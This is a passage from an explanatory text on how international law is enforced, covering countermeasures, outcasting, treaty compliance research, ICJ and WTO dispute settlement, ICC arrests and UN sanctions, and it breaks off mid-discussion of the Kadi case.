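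These limits keep disputes from escalating, but they also weaken deterrence. If a breach is worth 2 to a state and has an even chance of going undetected, a penalty of 2 will not deter it. The penalty would have to be at least 4, which may be out of proportion to the injury. The wronged state also acts as judge in its own case, and if a court later finds that there was no breach, the countermeasure is itself a breach.

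The International Law Commission left open whether states that were not directly injured may take countermeasures on behalf of a victim. If only the injured state may respond, a small state injured by a large one gets little from that right. The question became pressing in 2022, when Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. Lawyers still disagree about the legal basis for the freeze.

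### Outcasting in medieval Iceland and today

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that a legal system can leave enforcement to outsiders and can punish people by shutting them out of the benefits of cooperation. They argue that critics of international law look for the wrong kind of enforcement because the critics have in mind the modern state, where a legal system employs its own police and relies on physical force.

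They find a working example in medieval Iceland. Settlers, most of them Norwegian, set up a national assembly called the Allthing in 930, and the country governed itself until it submitted to Norway in 1262–64. It had a legislature and several levels of courts but no king, army, police or public prosecutors. Its only significant national officer, the Lawspeaker, recited a third of the laws from memory each year.

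An Icelander who suffered a wrong had to bring his own lawsuit against the offender. For a petty offence, the court imposed a fine of three marks. For a more serious one, it could declare the offender a lesser outlaw, who lost his property and had to leave the country for three years. A full outlaw was exiled for life, and anyone could kill him without penalty. The courts had nobody to collect fines or make outlaws leave, so the law punished refusal with a heavier sentence. Someone who did not pay his fine became a lesser outlaw, and a lesser outlaw who stayed in Iceland became a full one.

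The Icelanders also had an answer to the sanctioners' dilemma. A successful plaintiff received a share of the outlaw's property, which rewarded him for suing. Anyone who sheltered an outlaw or helped him escape risked outlawry himself, so neighbours had a reason to take part in the punishment. An outlaw could earn a reprieve by killing three other outlaws. Some Icelanders still preferred to feud, but a court judgment made it easier to gather allies and isolate an opponent.

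The comparison with states is helpful but imperfect. Icelandic law ultimately allowed people to kill an offender, and few people could survive in such a harsh country without their neighbours, but a large state can live with exclusion for years.

Modern treaties use exclusion in many forms. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can suspend the trading rights of a member that breaks the rules, and the others must then stop trading the controlled chemicals with it. Hathaway and Shapiro note that this avoids a familiar problem with reciprocity, since no country would protect the ozone layer by releasing more of the chemicals itself. The treaty ties a private benefit, trade, to ozone protection, a public good from which nobody can be excluded. The Council of Europe does something similar for human rights. Its members are answerable to the European Court of Human Rights, and it can expel a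 government that refuses to cooperate.

Outcasting works only if the target has something to lose. In 2011, Hathaway and Shapiro gave the example of Burma, which was already so isolated that other countries had few benefits left to withdraw. Exclusion also hurts the states that impose it, especially when the target is large. Antigua, for instance, won the right to retaliate against the United States in a trade dispute but had not used it, partly because it depended heavily on American trade. If members exclude one another too often, they can destroy the cooperation they meant to protect. Hathaway and Shapiro think this is why most such arrangements require a ruling before a member can be excluded.

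Expulsion can also end the obligation. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, and six months later Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Russians could no longer take their government to the European Court of Human Rights over anything it did after that date.

### Should breaches be managed or punished?

All these mechanisms assume that a state breaks a rule because it expects to gain. Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes rejected that assumption in their 1995 book *The New Sovereignty*. They thought governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that most breaches have other causes. A treaty's text may be ambiguous, so that each side believes it is complying. A government may lack the money, staff or control over its own territory to do what it promised. Some treaties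 also require changes that take years, so a state can be behind schedule without having given up.

On this view, threats usually don't address the problem. For example, a country that can't measure its emissions because it has no laboratory needs one. The Chayeses recommended regular reporting, technical help, ways to settle disagreements over meaning, and persuading states that lagged. They considered sanctions too costly and too hard to organise for everyday use. Scholars call this the managerial school.

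The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that the managerialists had misread their evidence. They agreed that compliance was high and punishment rare but, like the realists, thought this was because the treaties demanded little. They argued that a treaty's depth is what matters. Deeper cooperation brings larger shared gains but usually makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger enforcement.

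Suppose a shallow treaty, in each round of a repeated game, gives each side 2 if both comply, 1 if both cheat, and 2.5 to a state that cheats alone. Complying is worthwhile if d, the weight a government puts on the next round's payoff relative to this one's, is at least one third. A deeper treaty might give 4 for mutual compliance and 9 for cheating alone, with mutual cheating still at 1, and would need a d of at least 0.625. A government with a d of 0.5 would keep the shallow treaty without outside pressure but break the deep one. Someone who studied only the shallow treaty might conclude that states don't need enforcement.

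There is evidence that a state's capacity affects whether it keeps its promises, though greater capacity can also make some promises easier to break. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, cites a comparison of nine countries under five environmental agreements, which found administrative and technical capacity crucial to compliance. She adds that this applies less to treaties that require a government to refrain from something. In her own study of monetary rules, countries with more competent bureaucracies were more likely to break their promises, apparently because doing so meant running currency controls, which takes skilled officials.

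The two schools disagree more about what usually goes wrong than about what to do. The chapter *Coercive Enforcement of International Law* (2012) notes that even Henkin, who believed in a "culture of compliance", gave retaliation and sanctions a crucial role. Thompson thinks the division is overstated, since institutions that report and interpret also make it easier for states to punish. Still, Downs and his colleagues have the stronger argument about evidence, because high compliance can show that management is enough only if the treaty required a real change.

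### A test with monetary law

Simmons looked for such a change in the record of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A member that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest on debt. An importer who needs dollars to pay a foreign supplier, for example, must be able to get them. Governments are tempted to break this promise when foreign currency runs short. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent, and members that have not accepted can stay under transitional rules indefinitely. The IMF rarely punishes violations, so Article VIII is a good test of how much a legal promise can affect what governments do when there is little official force behind it.

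Simmons compared countries that had accepted Article VIII with countries that had not, using data on 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. She estimated the probability that a country would impose restrictions in a given year, controlling for its growth, reserves, balance of payments, exposure to swings in trade prices, and how long it had gone without restrictions. The probability was 87% for a country that had not made the commitment and 69% for an otherwise identical one that had. The gap was widest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country last had restrictions. It had almost vanished by the sixth year, when few countries of either kind were likely to bring restrictions back.

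She attributed the effect to reputation. Investors and suppliers prefer governments that keep their word, and a formal promise makes it more embarrassing to go back on a policy. Countries were more likely to break the rule when their neighbours did, perhaps because investors are more forgiving when a whole region is in trouble. Pressure from the IMF did not seem to explain the results, since countries that were borrowing from it restricted payments more often. Not every country kept the promise. The Dominican Republic restricted payments in all 31 years, even though it had accepted Article VIII throughout.

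von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that countries choose whether to accept Article VIII, and that those that do may differ from the rest in ways that Simmons had not measured. She compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If the people who take it are sicker to begin with, comparing the two groups will not reveal what the drug does. Here, the countries that signed may simply have been the ones already committed to open payments.

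The timing supported von Stein's suspicion. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the years just before they signed. After allowing for economic conditions, she could not distinguish the behaviour of countries that would sign within four years from that of countries that had already signed. IMF staff also generally encouraged members to remove their restrictions before accepting the obligation, which is consistent with her suspicion.

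Von Stein then built a statistical model that estimated which countries sign, and which signatories and non-signatories impose restrictions. It allowed unmeasured influences on signing, such as a government's belief in liberal economic policy, to affect restrictions as well. Among signatories, the influences that made a country more likely to sign also made it much less likely to impose restrictions. Accounting for this reduced the largest estimated effect of the commitment from 27 points to 13. She concluded that the obligation had little power of its own.

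Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to Von Stein in the same issue, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argued that a treaty can screen out governments that don't mean to comply and still constrain those that join, because even a sincere government will face temptations it did not foresee. A country that lifts its restrictions before signing may also be responding to the treaty. Von Stein had considered this but doubted it, partly because countries became more likely to reimpose restrictions after the year in which they signed, whereas concern for their new reputation should have made them less likely to do so.

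Simmons and Hopkins also showed that von Stein's method could not give reliable estimates, because her model included a marker for the years after signature, which perfectly predicted that a country had signed. They then reran her model without its correction for selection. For countries in their second year without restrictions, the estimated effect was 16 points, compared with 13 points with the correction. Most of the drop from 27 points therefore came from other choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time. When they matched signatories with similar non-signatories, they found effects close to Simmons's original ones.

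Their criticism of the method is convincing, but it doesn't settle how large the effect is. With the correction applied, the uncertainty range around the 13-point estimate ran from slightly below zero to 28, so the effect could be zero. Matching can only compare countries on measured characteristics, and von Stein's complaint was about unmeasured ones. Simmons also counted every restriction as a breach, though the IMF's board could temporarily approve some of them. The most defensible reading is that the promise probably helped governments stay open during the first few years, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Even that result comes from a field where investors can quickly punish a government by taking their business elsewhere.

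### When a rule becomes part of a state's own law

The legal scholar Harold Koh thought that calculations of this kind missed much of what happens inside governments. His 1997 article *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* describes a process in which states and private groups argue over a rule, a court or other forum interprets it, and governments gradually absorb the interpretation as parliaments write it into statutes, judges apply it, and ministries build it into their routines. A minister who wants to break the rule must then overcome officials and courts at home, even if no foreign government objects.

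Simmons's results partly fit this account. Among countries that had accepted Article VIII, those well above average on her six-point scale for the domestic rule of law were 45 percentage points less likely to break it than those well below average. Democracy alone made almost no difference. Koh would expect the habit of obeying the law at home to carry over into foreign affairs. Simmons preferred the explanation that investors already trust such governments, which therefore have more to lose from a breach. Her data can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be true.

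The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows how domestic resistance can work even in matters of national security. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have let the United States test space-based defences prohibited under the traditional reading. Senators and several of the treaty's negotiators objected, and Congress withheld money for tests that went beyond the traditional reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. The treaty's domestic defenders had weaker grounds for objecting to President George W. Bush's withdrawal in 2001, because it was lawful.

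## Who decides what an obligation requires, and do states obey?

Each government first interprets its own treaties, and its interpretation stands unless it has accepted a court or panel that can overrule it. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used that clause to license an Antarctic hunt that killed about 3,600 minke whales between 2005 and 2013, despite an international moratorium on commercial whaling. Australia thought the research was a pretext. Its opinion carried no more legal weight than Japan's, but both countries had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), so Australia could sue. In 2014 the Court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the clause did not cover the permits, because Japan could not justify the number of whales by its research aims.

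### How to read a treaty

Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out how to interpret a treaty, and courts apply them as customary law even to states that never joined the convention. Under Article 31, a reader starts in good faith from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The reader also considers later agreements between the parties and their consistent practice in applying the treaty. Article 32 allows the reader to consult the drafting records to confirm that reading, or to determine the meaning if the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. Article 33 covers treaties written in several languages. If the versions differ and the other rules don't resolve the difference, the reader adopts the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose.

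In the earlier example, a state has 35 missiles under a limit of 20 and claims that 15 of them are training dummies. In ordinary usage, a dummy is arguably not a missile. But an annex to the treaty might define a missile by its outer dimensions, which inspectors can measure. An exception that inspectors can't check would also fit badly with a treaty meant to make stocks easy to verify. The drafting records might show that one delegation proposed exempting dummies and the others refused. A competent lawyer for the state could still argue from the ordinary meaning. The rules of interpretation reduce the number of plausible readings, but someone with authority still has to choose among those that remain.

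### How a dispute reaches the ICJ

The ICJ has that authority only over states that have consented. Two states can make a special agreement to submit a particular dispute, as El Salvador and Honduras did with their border in 1986. Hundreds of treaties contain a clause that sends disputes about their meaning to the Court. A state can also declare that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general with any other state that has done the same. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, count 74 of these declarations.

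Many declarations exclude a great deal. The Philippines, for instance, exempts any dispute it considers essentially domestic, according to Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*. Among the Security Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force. Even so, in most cases one state sues another that would rather stay out of court. Of the 105 cases states had filed by December 2004, 75 relied on a treaty clause or a declaration and only 19 on a special agreement.

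A state can sometimes sue even if it wasn't injured. In 2019 The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar over its army's attacks on the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The Court let it proceed because every party to the Genocide Convention owes the duty to prevent genocide to all the others. South Africa relied on the same principle when it sued Israel over Gaza in December 2023. But the accused state must still have consented to the Court's jurisdiction. Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide in 2025, and the Court dismissed the case within two months because the Emirates had made a reservation to the convention's clause on disputes.

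While a case is pending, the Court can order provisional measures, which are temporary steps to protect the parties' rights. Governments long disputed whether these orders were binding. A case about Karl and Walter LaGrand settled the question. Arizona had sentenced the two German brothers to death without telling them of their right to contact a German consulate. It executed Karl in February 1999. Germany sued on 2 March, and the next day the Court ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay Walter's execution. Arizona executed him that day.

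In its 2001 judgment, the Court interpreted Article 41 of its Statute. The English text refers to measures that "ought to be taken", while the French refers to measures that must be taken ("doivent être prises"). Following the rule on languages in Article 33, the Court considered the Statute's purpose. It reasoned that it could not settle disputes if one party were free to destroy the other's rights before judgment, and concluded that its orders are binding.

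The Court's advisory opinions are not binding unless another agreement makes them so, as the constitution of the International Labour Organization does. In July 2024 the Court advised that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. The General Assembly set a twelve-month deadline, which Israel ignored. An opinion can still have a slow effect. In 2019 the Court advised the United Kingdom to give up the Chagos Islands, which Mauritius claims. The British government at first refused, but it opened talks in 2022 and in May 2025 signed a treaty to hand over sovereignty. The United States then objected to its plans to ratify the treaty.

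### Nicaragua and the veto

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and arming the Contras, rebels who were fighting its government. Three days earlier, the United States had tried to exclude Central American disputes from its optional declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The Court held that the United States had promised six months' notice of any such change, and took the case. The United States withdrew from the proceedings in January 1985. On 27 June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had violated the customary bans on force and intervention, and ordered it to stop and to pay compensation.

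The Reagan administration rejected the judgment, so Nicaragua turned to the Security Council. In July 1986 a draft resolution calling for full compliance won eleven votes, with three abstentions and an American veto. Nicaragua tried again in October, expressly invoking Article 94 of the UN Charter, and the vote was the same. The United States could vote on its own case because the duty to abstain does not cover Article 94. The General Assembly then urged compliance by 94 votes to three, but could not require it. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government on better terms with Washington dropped the claim before the Court had set the amount of compensation.

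Garay and colleagues report that the Council has never used its power under Article 94 to enforce a judgment. Honduras asked it to do so in 2002, complaining that El Salvador was delaying the marking of their border, but the Council took no enforcement action. Sebutinde, one of the Court's judges, writes that the Council will not step in unless the breach is serious enough to threaten international peace, and that it is even less likely to do so for provisional measures. Article 94 refers only to judgments, which gives a reluctant Council another reason not to enforce provisional measures.

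The Council has been more useful when both sides were willing to comply. In 1994 the Court awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a border area of 114,000 square kilometres that Libya occupied. Libya agreed to leave, and the Council sent observers to monitor the withdrawal, as Paulson (2004) recounts in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*.

### A government that tried to obey

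Mexico brought a case similar to LaGrand over its nationals on death row in the United States. In March 2004, the Court found in Avena, named after Carlos Avena, one of the prisoners, that the United States had failed to inform 51 Mexicans of their consular rights. It required the United States to review and reconsider their convictions and sentences. In February 2005, President George W. Bush directed state courts to carry out the reviews. A week later, his administration withdrew the United States from the protocol that had given the Court jurisdiction.

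Texas refused to obey the president. José Medellín, a Mexican whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder, appealed to the US Supreme Court. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the justices ruled six to three that the Avena judgment created an international obligation, but that American courts could not enforce it unless Congress passed a law allowing them to. The president could not make it enforceable on his own. The justices relied partly on Article 94, under which the only remedy for disobedience is an appeal to the Security Council. Because the United States holds a veto there, they doubted that the leaders who ratified the Charter had expected ICJ judgments to bind domestic courts automatically, and so the veto weakened the judgment inside the United States as well as at the UN.

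Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, defying a new ICJ order. In January 2009 the Court held that the United States had breached the order and still had to carry out the original judgment. Under international law, the division of power between Washington and Texas did not excuse the breach. Congress never passed the necessary law. Oklahoma's governor, by contrast, had commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, one of the 51, within weeks of the Avena judgment. US compliance thus varied from state to state, depending on the views of local officials whom the Court had no power to address.

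### Leaving after a defeat

Governments often respond to a defeat in court by trying to prevent another. The United States ended its optional declaration in October 1985, after losing the argument over jurisdiction in the Nicaragua case. On the day in October 2018 that Iran won an order under a 1955 friendship treaty, the United States announced that it would end the treaty. In November 2012, Colombia lost an area of sea to Nicaragua. Eight days later, it gave notice that it would leave the Pact of Bogotá, the Latin American treaty that had given the Court jurisdiction. These exits did not cancel the rulings that prompted them, but each removed some later disputes from the Court's reach, often those in which a government would have been least likely to obey.

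### How often do states obey the ICJ?

It is hard to say what counts as obedience. Japan cancelled its Antarctic hunt after the 2014 judgment. In 2015 it excluded disputes over marine life from its optional acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction and began a smaller hunt with a quota of 333 minke whales a year. It left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Japan complied if obedience means ending the programme, but perhaps not if it means accepting the Court's reasoning.

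Llamzon defines compliance as accepting a judgment as final and performing it reasonably and in good faith. He reserves "defiance" for cases where a state rejects the whole judgment as invalid and refuses to carry it out. Under these definitions, a government can miss deadlines for years without being defiant.

The legal scholar Constanze Schulte studied every ICJ judgment from 1946 to 2003 and found 27 cases with a ruling on the merits that required some action. She considered the record generally satisfactory, with open refusal in only a few cases, including Nicaragua's. She also gave some credit for late or partial compliance. In 1949, for example, the Court ordered Albania to compensate the United Kingdom for damage to two warships that had struck mines in the Corfu Channel. The two governments reached a settlement in 1992 and carried it out in 1996.

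Paulson examined 14 final judgments from 1987 to 2004. He found no direct defiance, but compliance was weaker in five cases. By his estimate, states fully complied with 80% of judgments up to 1987 and about 60% after that. With so few cases, the later rate depends heavily on which ones are counted. Counting all 14, states fully complied with nine, or 64%. Schulte left out two of these because they required nothing of the losing side, which lowers the rate to seven of 12, or 58%. Paulson also assumed compliance when information was scarce and nobody had complained, which may have made the record look better than it was.

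Llamzon re-examined the five weaker cases and concluded that nearly all the Court's decisions since the Nicaragua case had achieved "substantial, albeit imperfect, compliance". He was testing the claim by Shigeru Oda, an ICJ judge, that states would obey judgments in cases they had jointly submitted but resist those in which one had sued the other. Llamzon found that how a case reached the Court was a poor predictor of compliance. The border dispute between Honduras and El Salvador is a counterexample to Oda's claim. The two states submitted it jointly and accepted the 1992 judgment, but ten years later they had marked only 120 of the border's 233 miles. Llamzon's view that the Nicaragua case was the last one to meet open defiance now seems outdated, because in 2013 Colombia's president declared the judgment on its sea border with Nicaragua inapplicable until the two countries had a treaty.

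These studies don't explain why a state would obey a court that can't punish it. Ginsburg and McAdams argue in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004) that a ruling can change behaviour simply by changing what each side expects the other to do. Suppose two states claim the same strip of land. If one presses its claim and the other yields, the first gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both yield, they share the land and get 2 each, but if both press, they fight and each loses 3. If the rival presses with probability p, pressing is worth 4(1 − p) − 3p, or 4 − 7p, on average, and yielding is worth 2(1 − p), so yielding is better whenever p is above 0.4.

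Before the ruling, each side may hope that the other will back down. Once the Court awards the land to one of them, the loser expects the winner to press, so yielding is its best choice even though nobody will punish it for refusing. But if the loser is strong enough, or values the land enough, to gain 1 from a fight, it does better by pressing no matter what the winner does, and the ruling has no effect. Ginsburg and McAdams reviewed the ICJ's whole docket and found strong support for their theory in disputes over borders, other property-like claims and diplomatic immunities. They treated the use of force as the limit of the Court's influence.

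All the compliance rates share a bias, because the Court hears only disputes that states have consented to let it decide. A government that cares strongly about an issue can exclude it by reservation, withdraw its declaration or never make one. Cases against unwilling states also often end before the Court rules on the merits. Oda counted 28 completed cases in which the respondent had objected to the Court's jurisdiction, and 13 of them ended at that stage. A high compliance rate in the remaining cases is weak evidence of what would happen in the others.

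The same bias makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose that losing states obey 90% of rulings when the stakes are low and 20% when they are high. A court that hears 20 low-stakes cases and two high-stakes ones will record 84% compliance. If it hears ten high-stakes cases instead of two, the rate drops to 67%, even though no state has become less law-abiding.

### Orders and judgments since 2022

The ICJ now hears many more high-stakes cases. It issued ten provisional-measures orders in its first fifty years and eight in the twelve months to July 2024. Garay and colleagues estimate that the rate of compliance with these orders is about 50% and falling. States at war have ignored several of the main rulings issued since 2022.

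| Case and ruling | What the Court required | What the losing state did |
|---|---|---|
| DR Congo v. Uganda, judgment of February 2022 | Pay $325 million for an earlier war, in five yearly instalments | Called the award unfair, but paid the first $65 million on time |
| Ukraine v. Russia, order of March 2022 | Suspend the invasion | Refused and kept fighting |
| Armenia v. Azerbaijan, order of February 2023 | Ensure free movement on the road from Armenia to Nagorno-Karabakh | Set up a checkpoint in April and seized the whole territory in September |
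| Guyana v. Venezuela, orders of December 2023 and May 2025 | Leave control of a disputed region unchanged and hold no elections there | Passed a law making the region a Venezuelan state and elected a governor for it |
| South Africa v. Israel, three orders of January to May 2024 | Prevent genocide, let in aid and halt the offensive in Rafah | Denied any breach and continued the war, including in Rafah |

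Uganda's payment shows that a state may obey an expensive judgment when the war is over and only money is at stake. Complying with the other four rulings meant giving up something the governments were still pursuing.

The order on Rafah was also open to more than one reading. It required Israel to halt its offensive and any other action there that might create conditions of life capable of destroying Palestinians in Gaza as a group. Some judges took this to forbid the offensive altogether, while others thought it forbade only operations that would have that effect. Israel adopted the narrower reading and said its operations complied. The Court had no quick way to check that claim, and it did not clarify the order's wording.

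In February 2024 the Court decided that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim that Russia's invasion breached the Genocide Convention, because the convention does not regulate the use of force. Völkerrechtsblog's *When does the obligation to comply with provisional measures end* argues that the Court's order to suspend the invasion probably lapsed at that point. Russia had ignored the binding order for almost two years. The Charter rules against the invasion still applied, but no court had jurisdiction to enforce them against Russia at Ukraine's request.

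Alexianu (2024), in *Why the ICJ's provisional measures matter even if Israel doesn't immediately comply*, describes effects of the case other than compliance. Shortly before the January order, Israel's attorney general warned that calls to harm civilians might be crimes, and the government declassified documents to show that it had tried to protect them. Alexianu also expected campaigners in the Netherlands to use the order in their lawsuit against exports of aircraft parts to Israel. That February, a Dutch appeal court told the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter jets. The country's Supreme Court overturned the ban in October 2025 and sent the decision back to ministers. These effects are real, but the war continued, and the order's influence is hard to separate from that of wider public pressure on Israel.

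The Court has tried to make disobedience easier to see. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026), states have always submitted the compliance reports it asked for, even when they ignored the rest of an order. In January 2026 the Court published Myanmar's twelve reports and The Gambia's comments on them. Under a rule in force since February 2026, it must normally publish such reports, though it may make an exception if a party objects. The Court did not ask Russia for reports in 2022, and Gapsa (2022) suggests this may be because it expected Russia to disobey.

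Garay and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy. They argue that a state owes the duty to obey an ICJ ruling to all other states, because the Court is a principal alternative to war. Any state could then use countermeasures against one that disobeyed, and UN members could refuse to elect its nominees as judges. This would answer the question that the International Law Commission left open in 2001, at least for breaches of ICJ rulings. More states could lawfully punish a breach, but none would have a stronger reason to accept the losses that punishment would bring them.

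### Trade disputes at the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has more than 160 members, all of which accept its dispute system when they join. If consultations fail to settle a complaint within 60 days, the complaining government can insist on a panel, normally of three trade specialists. The panel's report becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Until 2019 either side could first appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, where three of the seven members heard each case.

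A government that loses a case gets a reasonable period to change its policy, usually no more than 15 months. If it doesn't, and the two sides can't agree on compensation, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, for example by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. As Hathaway and Shapiro observe, the members do the enforcing themselves. If the two sides disagree about the amount of retaliation, arbitrators set a yearly limit equal to the trade the winner is losing. Other members can block permission only if the winner joins them, so no state has anything like a Security Council veto.

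The remedy covers only future harm, so a government that breaks a rule can argue its case, lose, use up the compliance period and then repeal the offending law without paying for the harm done in the meantime. As in the repeated game described earlier, this delay makes cheating more attractive, even when everybody can see the breach.

### Antigua and the European Union

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, complained in 2003 that American laws against online betting shut out its gambling companies. It won before the panel, largely won again on appeal, and then won a ruling that the United States had failed to comply. Antigua claimed $3.4 billion a year in damages, but in December 2007 the arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by only $21 million a year.

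Tariffs would have done little for Antigua, because they would have raised the price of American goods for its own people without hurting the US economy. The arbitrators therefore let it suspend protection of American intellectual property. In principle, it could sell American films or software without paying the owners. Antigua received final permission in January 2013. Wary of its dependence on American trade, it has never used that permission, and the United States has kept its betting laws.

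The European Union had a very different experience with a tax break for American exporters. In 2002 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by $4 billion a year. The EU waited until March 2004 and then imposed extra duties of 5% on a long list of American goods, rising by one percentage point each month. That October, Congress repealed the tax break but let some companies keep it temporarily. The EU lifted its duties in January 2005 but threatened to restore them over this exception, which Congress ended in 2006.

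Both complainants had won under the same procedure, so the quality of the judges and the clarity of the ruling explain little of the difference in outcome. The EU could hurt American exporters enough that they would complain to their members of Congress, and it could absorb the damage to its own consumers. Brazil did almost as well as the EU. In 2009 it won the right to retaliate against American cotton subsidies, partly by suspending American patents and copyrights, and its economy was large enough to make that threat credible. The United States kept most of its subsidies but agreed in 2010 to pay $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton farmers, and it settled the dispute with a final $300 million in 2014.

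### Appeals that no one can hear

Appointing a member of the Appellate Body requires consensus, so any government can block an appointment. The United States complained under several presidents that the body missed its deadlines, treated its earlier rulings as precedents and invented obligations that governments had never accepted. In a 2020 report quoted by Garay and colleagues, the US Trade Representative argued that treating rulings as precedents usurped WTO members' exclusive right to interpret their own agreements. The Obama administration blocked one reappointment in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked every vacancy from 2017 from being filled. On 11 December 2019 only one member of the body remained, too few to hear a new appeal. That member's term ended in November 2020, and the United States has continued to block replacements.

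Governments kept the right to appeal, however, and a panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore block the ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body with no members. Lawyers call this "appealing into the void". The United States did it within days, in a dispute with India over steel duties. In December 2022 panels rejected the US claim that national security justified its 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs, and it appealed those rulings too. Indonesia did the same after losing a case to the EU over its own ban on nickel ore exports. The winners in these disputes had no authority to retaliate.

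China, the EU and other WTO members set up an interim appeal arrangement in April 2020, using an existing WTO rule that lets the parties to a dispute agree to arbitration. Members promise not to block rulings in disputes with one another by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. Instead, three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. Japan joined in 2023 and the United Kingdom in June 2025. The arrangement now covers more than half of world trade and more than fifty WTO members, counting each EU country separately.

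Its arbitrators had issued two awards by mid-2025. The first, in December 2022, largely upheld a ruling against Colombia's duties on frozen chips from Europe. The second, in July 2025, went against China, whose courts had been stopping patent holders from suing elsewhere. Most disputes between participants settled or ended without an appeal, which may mean the arrangement discourages stalling. It doesn't cover disputes with the United States or India, which have not joined. For such cases, the EU changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate if it wins before a panel and the loser appeals to the defunct Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. The EU would then be deciding for itself that it was entitled to punish another member, which the WTO's founders had tried to prevent.

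### Arrests without a police force

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, relies on states to arrest defendants because it has no police. It does not hold trials without the defendant present. In March 2023 its judges issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Mongolia, an ICC member, had a duty to arrest him when he visited in September 2024, but it received him with a guard of honour and argued that a serving head of state was immune. Mongolia lies between Russia and China and gets more than 90% of its fuel from Russia. That October the judges ruled that Mongolia had broken its obligations and referred it to the assembly of member states, which has no power to fine it. The Philippines handed over its former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, six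 years after leaving the Court. By then he had lost power and fallen out with his successor, so the government risked far less by arresting him than Mongolia would have by arresting Putin.

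## How often do Security Council sanctions succeed?

Unlike the International Court of Justice and the World Trade Organization, which leave enforcement largely to the winning side, the Security Council can order every UN member to stop trading with a state or to freeze its leaders' money. Between 1991 and 2013, its targeted sanctions succeeded about 10% of the time when the aim was to change the target's behaviour, and 27% of the time when it was to restrict what the target could do or to brand its conduct as unacceptable. Estimates of the success rate for economic sanctions in general, most of them imposed by single governments or small groups, range from 4% to 34%, largely because studies count different things.

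### From a threat to the peace to a frozen bank account

Before it imposes sanctions, the Council makes a finding under Article 39, usually that there is a threat to the peace. It has treated civil wars, coups, terrorism and the spread of weapons as threats, and it does not have to find that anyone broke the law. Article 41's list of sanctions dates from 1945 but is open-ended, so the Council has been able to add travel bans, asset freezes and embargoes on particular goods.

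Article 42 allows force if the Council considers that sanctions "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so the Council need not try sanctions first. No state has ever signed an agreement to supply troops under Article 43, so the Council authorises willing states to use "all necessary means" with forces they command themselves. Military enforcement therefore requires a resolution that no permanent member vetoes and a government prepared to fight.

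The Council normally creates a committee of all fifteen of its members to run a set of sanctions. The committee decides whom to list, grants exemptions and considers reports of violations. It works by consensus, so even an elected member can hold up a listing. Many committees have a small panel of experts in fields such as arms, finance and shipping. The experts trace cargoes and payments and report what they find, but they cannot search a ship or seize its cargo. Their mandate usually ends after about a year unless the Council votes to renew it. Röben, in *The Enforcement Authority of International Institutions*, classes this kind of monitoring as persuasion, because it relies on the prestige a state loses when an institution publishes its findings.

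Countries enforce Security Council sanctions through national law. Suppose a sanctions committee lists an arms dealer who keeps his money in Frankfurt. The EU adds his name to a regulation, German law makes it a crime to breach that regulation, and his bank freezes the account to avoid prosecution. If he keeps his money in a country that has no such law or never applies it, the listing may have no effect on him.

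Complying with sanctions can also be expensive. Under Article 50 of the United Nations Charter, a state that faces special economic problems because of sanctions on another state has a right to consult the Council, but no right to compensation. Twenty-one states invoked Article 50 over the 1990 embargo on Iraq, and the Council could do little more than appeal to other governments to help them.

### A court reviews a UN listing

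In October 2001 the Council's committee on al-Qaeda and the Taliban added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its sanctions list, and the EU froze his European assets within days. Neither body showed him the evidence against him, and the UN had no tribunal he could appeal to. He sued in the EU's courts, and in 2005 a lower court ruled that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives priority to Charter duties.

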